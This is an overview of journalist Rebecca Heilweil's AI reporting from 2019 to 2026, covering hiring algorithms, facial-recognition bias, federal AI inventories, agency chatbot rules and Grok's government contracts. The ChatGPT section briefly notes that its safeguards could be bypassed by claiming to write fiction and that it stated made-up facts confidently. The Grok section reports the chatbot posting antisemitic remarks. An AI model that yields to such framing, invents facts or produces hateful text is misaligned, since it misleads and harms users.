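# Rebecca Heilweil's reporting on artificial intelligence, 2019 to 2026

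## Biased algorithms and facial recognition: the Recode years, 2019 to 2022

Rebecca Heilweil is an American technology reporter who has covered artificial intelligence (AI) for three publications. The first was Recode, Vox's technology site, where she covered AI, algorithms and automation, according to *Rebecca Heilweil*, a profile on Wisconsin Public Radio's site. Talking Biz News reported at the time that she was leaving for FedScoop, a trade publication on US government technology, to cover federal agencies. Her subjects there included the lists of AI uses that those agencies must publish. In the autumn of 2025 she joined the business magazine Fast Company. *Fast Company hires Heilweil as senior writer* (Roush, 2025) gives her new beat as the technology industry broadly, including AI, and notes that Astra House will publish her history of the International Space Station in 2027.

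Most of the AI Heilweil covered at Recode sorted people by ranking job applicants or matching faces, often without their knowledge. She repeatedly asked whether it treated some groups worse than others.

### How a system becomes biased

Heilweil explained algorithmic bias in a 2020 article, "Why algorithms can be racist and sexist". The term refers to a pattern of errors or outcomes in an automated system that is worse for some groups of people than for others. To show how it arises, she began with a harmless example, in which an engineer wants a computer to tell books from other objects. The engineer gives it the texture, weight and dimensions of many objects, and labels each one as a book or not a book. The computer finds patterns in these examples, which are its training data, and applies those patterns to new objects. Because the computer's rule for what counts as a book comes from the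 examples and not from the engineer, flaws in the examples carry over into the rule.

A lopsided sample is the easiest flaw to picture. If the engineer shows the computer almost no paperbacks, it will do badly on them. Face-matching software will likewise do badly on dark-skinned women if its developers gave it few photographs of them.

The answers a computer learns from can also be wrong. An employer has no record of how good each applicant would be at a job, only of the people it hired before, and a computer trained on that record learns to imitate the earlier choices. Heilweil's example was a résumé screener that Amazon built, according to Reuters, from ten years of applications, most of them from men. The program learned to mark women down. It also used proxies, which are facts that stand in for others. Attendance at a women's college, for instance, reveals an applicant's sex even if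 nobody enters it, so deleting the field for sex does not fix the problem. Amazon said that the tool did not work, for several reasons, and that it never used it, so the case shows how this bias arises but is not evidence that anyone lost a job because of it.

Heilweil's sources thought better data would only partly solve this problem. Lily Hu, then a doctoral candidate at Harvard who studied fairness in AI, told her that a system's fair performance on old data doesn't guarantee it will be fair to people it has yet to judge. Tests can also miss failures that affect a particular group, since a tool that works well for white women may still fail Black women. Heilweil doubted that clean criminal justice data could exist, because police records reflect where officers chose to patrol and whom they chose to stop.

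Hu's other, more fundamental objection was that predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend does not settle whether that prisoner deserves parole, which is a question about values that no amount of data can answer. Heilweil adopted a version of this view herself, writing that some algorithms probably should not exist. That is a much stronger position than asking for representative training data, and she includes both in the explainer without quite choosing between them. The piece is a synthesis of other people's research rather than an investigation, and it is valuable because it distinguishes the faults engineers can fix from those they can't.

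### Hiring software and the Illinois law

In *Artificial Intelligence Will Help Determine If You Get Your Next Job*, Heilweil (2019) reported that AI was not yet making job offers, but that recruiters were using it to make the first round of cuts and even to decide who sees a job advertisement. Vendors often built these tools from data on previous or similar applicants, which raised the same problem Amazon had encountered. She cited a LinkedIn survey in which 67 percent of hiring managers and recruiters said AI was saving them time, though this doesn't show whether they hired better people.

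The most disputed product of the period came from HireVue, a Salt Lake City company that sells video interviews. According to an October 2019 Washington Post report, quoted at length in Language Log's *Lombroso and Lavater, reborn as fake AI*, the software analyzed applicants' facial movements, word choice and voice as they answered questions on camera, then ranked them by an "employability" score. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) pointed out in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that HireVue advertised its assessments as revealing traits such as "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes". EPIC objected that the company judged applicants by a secret formula.

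HireVue defended its interviews as fairer than human judgment. In a statement to WBUR (2019), a Boston public radio station, it said that they helped a wider pool of job seekers and kept employers from dismissing candidates over their name, age, race or career gaps. It also told Bloomberg Government, for *AI's Eyes on Job Interviews Prompts Law on Disclosure, Data Use*, that psychologists and data scientists continually tested the system for bias, and that each interview produced tens of thousands of data points, so no single one could rule out a candidate. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, replied in the same article that a developer's intentions don't matter if the effect is discriminatory.

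The data-points argument is weak given HireVue's own description of its method, which was to look for what top performers in a job had in common. If an employer's top performers are mostly of one kind, more measurements give the software more proxies for that kind. Analyzing faces adds another problem, because people do not all show emotion in the same way. Mutale Nkonde, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, made this point to Heilweil in 2020 about cars that monitor drivers for tiredness.

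In January 2021, HireVue announced that it had stopped analyzing applicants' faces the previous March because its research showed that visual analysis no longer added much to what it could predict from language, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. In the summer of 2020, Heilweil was still describing HireVue as a company that scanned applicants' faces with AI, months after it had apparently stopped and months before it told anyone. Even a reporter who covered the subject professionally could not tell what the product did, which is fairly good evidence for EPIC's complaint about secrecy.

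Illinois tried to address that secrecy with its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which took effect in January 2020. Before using AI to analyze video interviews, employers must tell applicants, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent (see the law firm Hunton's *Illinois Seeks to Impose Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Job Interviews*). Jaime Andrade, a state representative who co-sponsored the act, told Marketplace in *Illinois cracks down on AI interviews* (2020) that nobody yet knew whether AI picked the best candidates. He worried about how it would assess an applicant who twitches or moves too much.

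Lawyers quickly found gaps in the bill. LexBlog's *Companies Using Video Interviewing Beware New Obligations for Positions Based in Illinois* (2019) warned employers that it did not define AI or say how much they had to explain. Employers may not have been able to give an honest explanation anyway if the vendor would not disclose its formula.

The act is still in force. RiskTemplate's *Illinois AI Video Interview Act* (2026), a vendor's compliance guide, stresses two duties that employers tend to underrate. An applicant can demand that a video be deleted within 30 days, including backups and the AI vendor's copies. An employer that relies solely on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview must also report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state, so it can presumably avoid this duty by having a person take some part in the choice. A 2024 amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act,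 which took effect in January 2026, goes beyond disclosure and forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate. The National Law Review reminded employers who score video interviews that they must comply with the older act as well.

### Clearview AI and the June 2020 retreat

Facial recognition software compares images of faces. One-to-one comparison confirms a claimed identity, as when a phone checks that its owner is unlocking it. One-to-many comparison searches a database for anyone who resembles a given face. Police mostly want one-to-many comparison, and the number of people it can identify depends on the size of the database.

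Clearview AI, a New York start-up, had built a facial recognition database by copying photographs from websites and social media without asking the people in them. Kashmir Hill of the New York Times exposed the company in January 2020, when the database held more than 3 billion images and hundreds of law enforcement agencies were using it. Within weeks, Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, Venmo and LinkedIn had sent letters demanding that it stop, and plaintiffs had filed class actions in Illinois and Virginia, according to Axios' *Clearview brings privacy concerns from facial recognition into focus* (2020). Clearview's database could include anyone with a picture online, while the older police databases of mug shots and driver's license photos already covered more than half of Americans, according to a 2016 Georgetown estimate that Heilweil cited.

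Despite all this, the company is still operating. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), it agreed to sell its service in the US only to government bodies, which were already its main customers. It now claims to have more than 70 billion images. It signed a $9.2 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement in 2025 and a one-year, $225,000 contract with Customs and Border Protection in February 2026.

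Larger companies seemed to go the other way. In the second week of June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three of them pulled back within four days. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon barred police from using its software for one year, according to EPIC's *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell the technology to US police departments "until we have a national law in place", as Vanian (2020) reported the same day in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition technology*.

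The three companies gave up little, according to *Black Lives Matter could change facial recognition forever* (2020), a column in The Nation Thailand, which pointed out that none of them was a major supplier to police. The true market was hard to see because, as Vox's *Big Tech Companies Back Away From Selling Facial Recognition to Police* (2020) noted, both agencies and vendors tend to keep quiet about what they use. Amazon extended its one-year pause indefinitely in 2021, which Crockford and Takei of the ACLU considered a major milestone. But such pauses did not bind other companies, including Clearview, which did not announce one.

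### The evidence on bias, and what it implies

Two studies were central to this debate. One was *Gender Shades*, published in 2018 by Joy Buolamwini, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Timnit Gebru. They collected 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped the faces by sex and skin tone, and tested whether products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii could tell men from women. According to Physics World, errors reached nearly 35 percent on darker-skinned women, while the products were about 99 percent accurate on white men. The study showed that commercial face software could be much less accurate for some groups than for others. People often mistakenly cite its figures as error rates for identifying suspects, but it did not measure how often a search picks out the wrong person.

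In December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face matching directly, running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on some 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people from government files. It counted several kinds of error, including false matches, in which the software identifies two different people as the same person. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data is a cause. That is broadly consistent with Heilweil's explainer.

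Facial recognition software reduces each face to a set of numbers, gives every pair of faces a similarity score, and declares a match when the score passes a cutoff that its operator or developer has chosen. If the software is poor at telling the members of some group apart, different people in that group will get high scores, and the same cutoff will produce more false matches among them.

An illustration, with invented round numbers, shows why this matters more in a search than on a phone. Suppose police search a database of one million faces with software whose false-match rate is 1 in 100,000. The expected number of false matches is

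1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10.

Now suppose the suspect belongs to a group with a false match rate ten times higher, and assume for simplicity that this rate applies across the whole database. The same search gives about 100 false matches. At most one person in the database is the suspect, so at least 10 of 11 candidates are innocent at the lower rate, and 100 of 101 at the higher rate. A phone makes one comparison at a time, so it would hardly ever go wrong at either rate. Operators can raise the cutoff to shorten the list, but then they miss more true matches.

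The arithmetic also helps explain the 96 percent misidentification rate in Heilweil's 2020 coverage. Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he did not commit, in the first known false arrest from a faulty face match. The city's police chief gave the 96 percent figure for the software, but it was a remark about his own department, not a test result. A search that returns a long list of candidates can be wrong about nearly all of them even when the software is quite accurate at comparing two faces.

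Defenders of the technology reply that the best algorithms are far better than the average one. NIST's report supported this, finding that the most accurate algorithms tended to have much smaller gaps between groups and that some one-to-many searches showed no measurable difference. Accuracy has improved a lot since. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors at about one in 1,000 under good conditions and finds that error rates have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations. The gaps between groups have shrunk but remain, and they seem to be larger for blurred surveillance images, which police often have and benchmarks measure least well.

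By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after bad face matches, most of them of Black people, by the Federation's count. The software was rarely the only cause. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after police relied on a grainy picture of a man in a hood. Officers detained Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the footage was not pregnant. A white grandmother from Tennessee lost her home after spending nearly six months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. News reports traced that match to Clearview. Nine is few compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York police made with the help of facial recognition in their first five years of using it, but the count includes only errors that came to light, and the true total is unknown.

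Facial recognition could still do harm even if engineers closed the accuracy gaps entirely. Jake Laperruque of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Heilweil that the effects could be severe if the technology failed, because a false lead can become the basis of a case, and also severe if it worked and the police used it to list the people at a protest or a political rally. Her explainer had made the same point with China's use of AI to track and profile its Uighur minority. More training data from neglected groups would reduce false matches but also make the surveillance more effective.

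### How to ban what everyone already uses

Members of Congress responded to the events of June 2020 with a bill to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition and other biometric technologies until another law allowed it. Heilweil (2020), in *How Can Facial Recognition Be Banned When It's Already Everywhere?*, asked what such a ban could mean when Apple was adding the technology to doorbells that same month. Senator Jeff Merkley, one of the bill's sponsors, had told Recode that he became interested in the technology after seeing how quickly his iPhone's Photos app could find every picture of a family member.

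Heilweil compared how consumer products use facial recognition. Face ID unlocks an iPhone by comparing a face with the owner's, and it keeps the data on the device. Facebook's photo-tagging identifies a user's friends. Google and Apple home cameras can recognize visitors who never agreed to it. Amazon's Ring doorbells did not have facial recognition, but Ring had partnerships with police departments and had asked test users what they would think of the feature. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a "sliding scale of harm" for judging such cases, and a product's position on the scale depends less on the algorithm than on whose faces it scans and who can search them.

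San Francisco's legislators ignored such differences and had to amend their ban after discovering that it had outlawed the police department's own iPhones. Boston wrote in an exception for unlocking personal devices. Brian Hofer, who helped draft the San Francisco law, told Heilweil that a single clear bill covering both government and consumer uses was probably impossible. Researchers at the Algorithmic Justice League, the group Buolamwini founded, wanted a new federal office modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. Heilweil concluded that regulation would have to be piecemeal, and that even an effective police ban would leave the technology in everyday life.

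The piecemeal part has proved largely accurate. Congress did not pass the 2020 bill, and the controls that have had practical effect came from elsewhere. Her article already described one of them. Illinois requires explicit permission before a company collects biometric data, so Google did not offer face recognition on its home cameras there, and Facebook agreed to a $550 million settlement over photo-tagging (the article mistakenly gives the sum as $550 billion). Another control came from the FTC. In the 2020 explainer, Nicol Turner-Lee of the Brookings Institution had argued that the agency could act against some AI tools without a new law. It later did so against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, banning it from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. The stores had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, disproportionately in non-white neighborhoods, and in one case had searched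 an 11-year-old girl.

### ChatGPT arrives

Near the end of her time at Recode, Heilweil turned to generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within about a week she had written *AI Is Finally Good at Stuff, and That's a Problem*, which the website Portside republished. More than a million people had tried the chatbot by then. She explained that it predicts what to write next from the text it has processed, and compared it to the Gmail feature that suggests the end of a sentence.

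Her evidence that something had changed came mostly from professors. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School had asked his business students to use GPT, the model behind the chatbot, to write an essay on a topic from his course. The essays were reasonable, though not A work, and got past Turnitin, a plagiarism checker. Kris Jordan, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, gave the model his final exam, and it got a perfect score. One Twitter user reported that it scored around the 52nd percentile on a mock SAT. These are anecdotes, and an exam whose questions resemble material on the internet overstates the ability of a system that has processed much of that material. Heilweil recognized this problem and noted that the model did best on commonly discussed subjects such as Shakespeare's plays.

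Heilweil was equally interested in the chatbot's flaws. It gave made-up facts in a confident tone, and the programming site Stack Overflow had banned its answers because so many were incorrect. Users could get around its safeguards by saying they were writing fiction. An earlier version had produced Islamophobic text, which fits the point in her explainer almost three years before that systems trained on people's writing also pick up their prejudices. She acknowledged that such flaws might comfort people who feared for their jobs or safety, but added that AI was getting better.

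The "problem" in her headline was mainly cheating, which raised the question of which skills people should keep learning. Phillip Dawson, who studies exam cheating at Deakin University in Australia, told her that his eighth-grade math teacher had warned him not to depend on a calculator because he would not always have one in his pocket.

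## Federal agencies and their AI: the FedScoop years, 2023 to 2025

By the summer of 2023, ChatGPT had appeared in the US government's public lists of the AI it uses. The Department of Transportation had listed it as a coding aid for air traffic staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA told Heilweil that it did not use ChatGPT, and the department deleted the entry, calling it an "error". Outsiders still could not tell whether FAA staff had used the tool. FedScoop later entered the story for a trade journalism prize, in a submission published as Azbee Awards' *Government's adoption of AI*. Heilweil and her colleague Madison Alder went on to examine the lists across the government.

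### What agencies have to disclose

The lists are called AI use case inventories. President Trump required them in Executive Order 13960, which he signed in December 2020. Agencies had to record their current and planned uses of AI, check each use against the order's principles, and share the record with other agencies. Every year they also had to publish the uses that were not classified or sensitive. The order exempted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and independent regulators. The instructions were to come from the Federal Chief Information Officers Council, a group of agency technology chiefs led by officials from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

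A use case is a particular job for AI, such as analyzing drone photographs. Heilweil and Alder reviewed more than 20 large agencies for FedScoop's *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that's a problem* (August 2023) and found that the agencies' descriptions of their use cases varied widely. The State Department and the Social Security Administration gave a name, a summary and the office responsible. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) also gave when the use began and whether a contractor did the work, and the Commerce Department gave a contact for some entries.

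Agencies could leave out research and development and anything whose disclosure might endanger privacy, law enforcement or national security. OMB's 2023 draft guidance was looser still, since agencies had to report uses publicly only "to the extent practicable". EPIC's *Civil Society Letter re White House OMB RFC* (2023) criticized that phrase as a hedge that weakened accountability.

In March 2024, OMB issued a memo on how agencies should govern their AI, along with much fuller draft instructions for their inventories. Agencies would fill in a standard form for each use and post the public entries as a machine-readable file, according to FedScoop's *White House hopeful 'more maturity' of data collection will improve AI inventories*. That made the lists easier to compare, but the exemptions for defense and intelligence remained. Agencies could also report some details to OMB without making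 them public, according to OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*.

The second Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) told agencies to adopt AI faster while "maintaining strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". The Federation of American Scientists and other groups had urged the administration to keep the inventories as detailed as they were. The inventory requirement remained in place, and OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* cites the 2020 order, a later statute and the new memo as its legal basis.

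### What the lists left out

In August 2023, Heilweil and Alder compared each agency's inventory with what the agency had disclosed elsewhere. The Transportation Security Administration listed only a program for assessing COVID-19 risk at airports and left out its facial recognition program. The omission is significant because such software can produce false matches more often for some groups of people than for others. The Department of Housing and Urban Development said it had no AI, although a 2020 report had identified a prototype chatbot there. The Small Business Administration also found none, in the same month that it announced it was using AI to vet loan applications. A spokesperson said the first phase of the agency's search had covered only internal operations.

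The distinction between planned uses, which belong in an inventory, and research, which does not, caused more trouble. The Environmental Protection Agency left out several projects that its homeland security office had presented in July 2022, telling the reporters that the projects were still in development.

This method produces solid evidence of individual omissions because the evidence comes from the agency's own publications. It cannot find a use that an agency has never mentioned, and it gives no overall rate of omission. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), a Stanford study of up to 220 agencies, had already examined the problem more systematically. It found that nearly half had failed to publish an inventory, including some with demonstrable uses of machine learning.

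That December, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report on 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty of them reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, and three reported none. Only five of the 20 gave complete information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, and two inventories included technology that the agencies later decided was not AI. The full report counts 516 planned uses, 228 in production and 346, more than a quarter of the total, for which the government's records did not show whether the AI was running.

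Agencies had publicly disclosed about 888 of the uses the auditors found, while the White House's combined spreadsheet listed a little over 700, according to FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are 'not fully comprehensive and accurate,' GAO reports*. GAO counted 375 publicly disclosed uses at NASA, but the spreadsheet listed 33.

GAO's findings support the earlier reporting, but its auditors measured something different. They checked the entries agencies had filed against the inventory rules, which can expose blank fields but is a poor way to find a missing facial recognition program. Their interviews suggest that many of the faults came from confusion rather than concealment. Agencies blamed staff errors and differing readings of the instructions. Officials at Veterans Affairs said they had made up their own labels for a project's stage because the template's choices did not fit and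 did not include "other". GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and many of those on inventories were still open in mid-2024. Homeland Security submitted a newer inventory to close its case, but GAO found gaps in that one too.

Heilweil had meanwhile interviewed Lynne Parker, who led the committee that drafted the 2020 order and worked on AI in both the Trump and Biden White Houses. In FedScoop's *Ex-White House official says improved artificial intelligence inventories could help OMB guidance*, Parker called the lists "spotty" and said the first year's effort had mostly been checking a box. She thought OMB should start from the lists' purposes, which were to inform the public, let agencies learn from each other, and help OMB write rules. If OMB needed to know which uses called for safeguards, for example, it could ask agencies to sort their entries that way. Parker is a strong source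 on what the order was meant to achieve, but her explanation of why it stalled, that Biden's officials had other priorities, is more of an impression. OMB did not respond to Heilweil's questions.

Parker also considered consistent rules for using AI more fundamental than the inventories. This is a fair warning against treating a complete list as the goal, although OMB would struggle to write sensible rules for systems it doesn't know about. Heilweil had reported in FedScoop that a House oversight subcommittee was expected to take up the inventories, and it did. Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, told its members that the inventories were "very much work in progress".

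The lists have since grown. In *AI in Action*, Clare Martorana (2025), then the federal chief information officer, reported more than 1,700 publicly disclosed uses at 37 agencies in 2024 and presented this as a doubling of AI use in a year. But an inventory counts disclosures, so better instructions would raise the count even if agencies had bought nothing new. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which also drew on jobs data and interviews, likewise found faster adoption, concentrated in a few large agencies.

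A newer difficulty is that software companies add AI to products agencies already own. Nick Marinos of GAO said in GovCIO Media's *Agencies Need Real-Time Visibility to Keep Pace With AI Risks* that this left officials without confidence in their own totals.

### One chatbot, different rules

The inventories recorded how agencies used AI as institutions. Chatbots raised a more immediate problem, because any employee with a browser could paste a government document into one. In February 2024, Alder and Heilweil published *How risky is ChatGPT?* in FedScoop, which compared agency policies using public records requests and questions to officials. The policies varied widely, as three of the departments show.

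| Department | Rule on ChatGPT | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Conditionally approved | Public information only, with a manager's permission and training |
| Agriculture | Barred from official use | The department had rated the risk "high" |
| Veterans Affairs | Unavailable on the department's network | An existing ban on putting sensitive data into unapproved systems |

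Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs both worried that sensitive data would reach a company's servers. Veterans Affairs took away employees' opportunity to send it, while Homeland Security relied on employees to recognize which information was public and use only that. Agriculture had the strictest written policy, but OpenAI disputed the relevance of a software vulnerability cited in the department's risk assessment.

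Other agencies fell in between. The Energy Department temporarily blocked ChatGPT but made exceptions for staff who needed it, and set up a sandbox, a closed testing environment, with Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. The Education Department conditionally approved public chatbots and said it knew of nobody there using generative AI. The National Science Foundation, whose reviewers read other scientists' unpublished ideas, issued guidance on AI in the review of grant proposals and was still compiling a list of acceptable uses.

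The evidence for the comparison is uneven. Alder and Heilweil obtained the policies of Agriculture, Interior and USAID through records requests, but for many other agencies they had only a spokesperson's summary, and four departments did not respond. Even the written policies don't show whether employees followed them.

For FedScoop's *Homeland Security employees expressing 'good interest' in using public generative AI tools*, Heilweil interviewed Eric Hysen, Homeland Security's chief information officer. Hysen could say with authority how the approval process worked. He also described "clear demand" for ChatGPT and Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot, but acknowledged that the department was not specifically tracking how much employees used each tool.

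The department later got around the data problem by building its own chatbot, DHSChat, inside a secure environment. In *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*, Boyce announced it for about 19,000 headquarters employees and wrote that thousands of staff had already taken the training for commercial tools. A chatbot that keeps data inside the agency removes the main reason for a ban, and AI companies were soon selling versions of their products to the government on that basis.

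### AI companies as suppliers and lobbyists

In November 2024, Heilweil reported on OpenAI's government customers in FedScoop's *OpenAI further expands its generative AI work with the federal government*. Federal contract records showed that the National Gallery of Art had bought licenses. NASA had taken out a one-year license for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for organizations, and the Internal Revenue Service had bought 150 licenses for use in the Treasury Department. Los Alamos National Laboratory was also using the product, and the Air Force Research Laboratory was about to try it for administrative work and basic coding.

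Contract records are strong evidence of a purchase but weak evidence of anything after it, and Heilweil noted that it was unclear how many of the 150 licenses anyone had used. An unnamed source told her only that the Treasury had at one point tested ChatGPT with a small group. OpenAI itself assured her that the Air Force work involved no classified systems or data and that company policy forbade using its technology to develop weapons.

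OpenAI has since set its prices to encourage wide adoption. In 2025 it offered ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, according to OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire US federal workforce*. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, announced that the next agreement is due to start in October 2026, run for 27 months and charge according to use. That agreement waives the license fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halves the normal price of usage, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. What agencies pay will therefore depend on how much their employees have come to rely on the product.

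OpenAI wanted policy changes from the government as well as contracts. Later in November 2024, FedScoop's *OpenAI's new policy blueprint for AI imagines a role for government* described a policy document that Heilweil had seen before the company presented it in Washington. OpenAI proposed special economic zones where states and the federal government would build energy systems for AI. It also wanted a National Transmission Highway Act to speed up construction of power lines, fiber and gas pipelines, and a North American alliance to compete with China. It cited the Navy's experience with nuclear power as a resource for rebuilding industry.

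The blueprint justified these proposals by citing economic growth and national security. Heilweil observed that the energy and infrastructure projects would benefit the companies asking for them. The case for more power lines could still be sound, but the companies' interest in it is a reason to want independent estimates of the need. By 2026 OpenAI was also proposing federal testing of the most capable models. Its new blueprint, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, would require evaluation by a government center but not let the center block a release.

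In 2023 the Biden White House relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies to test their systems for safety, share information about risks and develop ways to identify AI-generated content. Fifteen companies had signed by the end of that year, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, so these commitments did not apply to GPT-4.

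After Trump won the 2024 election, Heilweil asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their commitments. *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, a FedScoop article to which Alder contributed, reported that only Inflection AI and Scale AI clearly said yes, while Nvidia said its position had not changed. Amazon, IBM, Salesforce and OpenAI sent statements that avoided the question. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to two tweets by its chief executive, Sam Altman, one of them congratulating Trump. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The replies showed how little the pledges bound the companies once Biden was leaving office, though a vague reply does not prove that a company stopped testing its models.

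Heilweil's sources disagreed about how much this mattered. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings expected the companies to face less pressure to act in the public interest. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought they would keep investing in much of the same work. Both could be right, because the companies were likely to do much of the promised work regardless, and could most easily drop telling the public about it. Google and Salesforce had published progress updates under Biden, and Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute expected the new administration to press much less for that kind of openness. The commitments had never had legal force, so Trump had nothing to repeal.

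Trump set out his own approach in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Heilweil's FedScoop article *Open-source AI could provide 'geostrategic value,' Trump AI plan says* covered the plan's support for open-source and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to the plan, such models could become global standards, so the United States should want the leading ones to be American. Critics worried about security and misuse, and a developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it.

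Heilweil noticed that the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) did not encourage the government to use open models itself. This is odd, because the plan gives a good reason to do so: many governments have sensitive data that they cannot send to the companies behind closed models. The same worry had led agencies to block ChatGPT. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, had told FedScoop in 2023 that government purchasing could give open-source AI the market it lacked. Whitney McNamara of the consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies replied that proprietary software was sometimes the better choice and that the plan was the wrong place to settle the matter.

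### Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had never publicly signed the voluntary commitments. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". That same week, FedScoop found signs that the government was preparing to use it.

FedScoop's *Grok for gov?* drew on a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that apparently belonged to GSA and described a sandbox where agencies could test AI models. In a section titled "Introduce Grok 3", someone who appeared to be a GSA employee was trying unsuccessfully to get access to the model. Several names on the page matched those of people affiliated with GSA. Two unnamed people also told FedScoop that GSA had approved Grok for GSAi, its internal AI tool. Another official, who did not know about Grok's inclusion, compared adding a model to adding an option to a menu. GSA replied that it was evaluating several leading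 AI products and welcomed all American companies that accepted its terms. After the story appeared, the page was no longer public.

Heilweil's own story, *Elon Musk's Grok is now working with the US government*, followed in FedScoop on July 14. Its new information was xAI's announcement of "Grok for Government." The company said that it had a contract with the Defense Department and that any agency could now buy its products through GSA. Heilweil also cited the GitHub discussion, the two unnamed sources and the same noncommittal statement from GSA. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, put the Pentagon contract at up to $200 million. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced contracts with leading AI companies the same day.

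The headline slightly overstated this evidence. The Pentagon contract was real, but a listing on GSA's price list only means that agencies can buy a product. The GitHub page was better evidence of what civilian employees were doing, and it showed them attempting a test.

The gap between selling Grok to the government and agencies using it became obvious in August, when GSA launched USAi, a government-wide AI platform, without it. Wired reported that a planned deal with xAI had collapsed over the antisemitic posts. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* added that a document on the website of Carahsoft, a government software reseller, was marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25", though the site no longer listed xAI's federal contract. GSA said that leaving a model out was not a final decision. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said the agency would test Grok 3 and Grok 4 together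 and take the results to a safety board. xAI did not comment.

More than 30 advocacy groups asked OMB to keep Grok out of federal systems (Fortune, 2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Pentagon's Grok contract in a September letter, raising concerns about the chatbot's misinformation and xAI's access to sensitive data (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"*, 2025).

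Two weeks later GSA made a deal for Grok anyway. An official said GSA's safety team had tested Grok 4 and found that it met the agency's guidelines, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) reported a price of 42 cents per agency through March 2027.

Agencies can still buy Grok on those terms in late 2026. It is unclear how much they use it, because neither a 42-cent price nor a contract's upper limit measures use. Civilian agencies covered by the 2020 order are supposed to list any use of Grok in their inventories, but the Defense Department, xAI's largest known federal customer, does not have to publish an inventory.

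## AI companies and AI's dangers: Fast Company, from October 2025

At FedScoop, Heilweil could compare an agency's account of its AI with the inventory it had to publish, but private companies publish no such list. Prometheus, an AI company that Jeff Bezos runs with the scientist Vik Bajaj, was valued at $41 billion in November 2026, and its website showed little more than its logo. Heilweil investigated the company through the people it had hired, in an article that Fast Company published on November 18.

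### Who works at Prometheus

The investigation covered the backgrounds of 130 employees and found that Prometheus was recruiting from aerospace, biotech, defense and other fields, according to the summary on Authory, a site that hosts Heilweil's portfolio. Fast Company also built a database of the workforce.

Reporters can reconstruct a workforce because employees leave traces that their employer does not control. The obvious place to start is LinkedIn, where people name their employers. Patents and research papers often give affiliations, and former colleagues announce departures. A reporter then has to remove duplicates and check that each person works there, since anyone can list a company on a profile. Sorting people by background also takes judgment, because an engineer who spent ten years at a chipmaker and two at a rocket company could reasonably fit either category.

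Corporate records can add details that profiles leave out. WIRED's *Jeff Bezos’ New AI Venture Quietly Acquired an Agentic Computing Startup* is based on Delaware filings showing that Bajaj formed an entity to buy the start-up General Agents the morning after a dinner in San Francisco, and that the entity and General Agents merged four days later.

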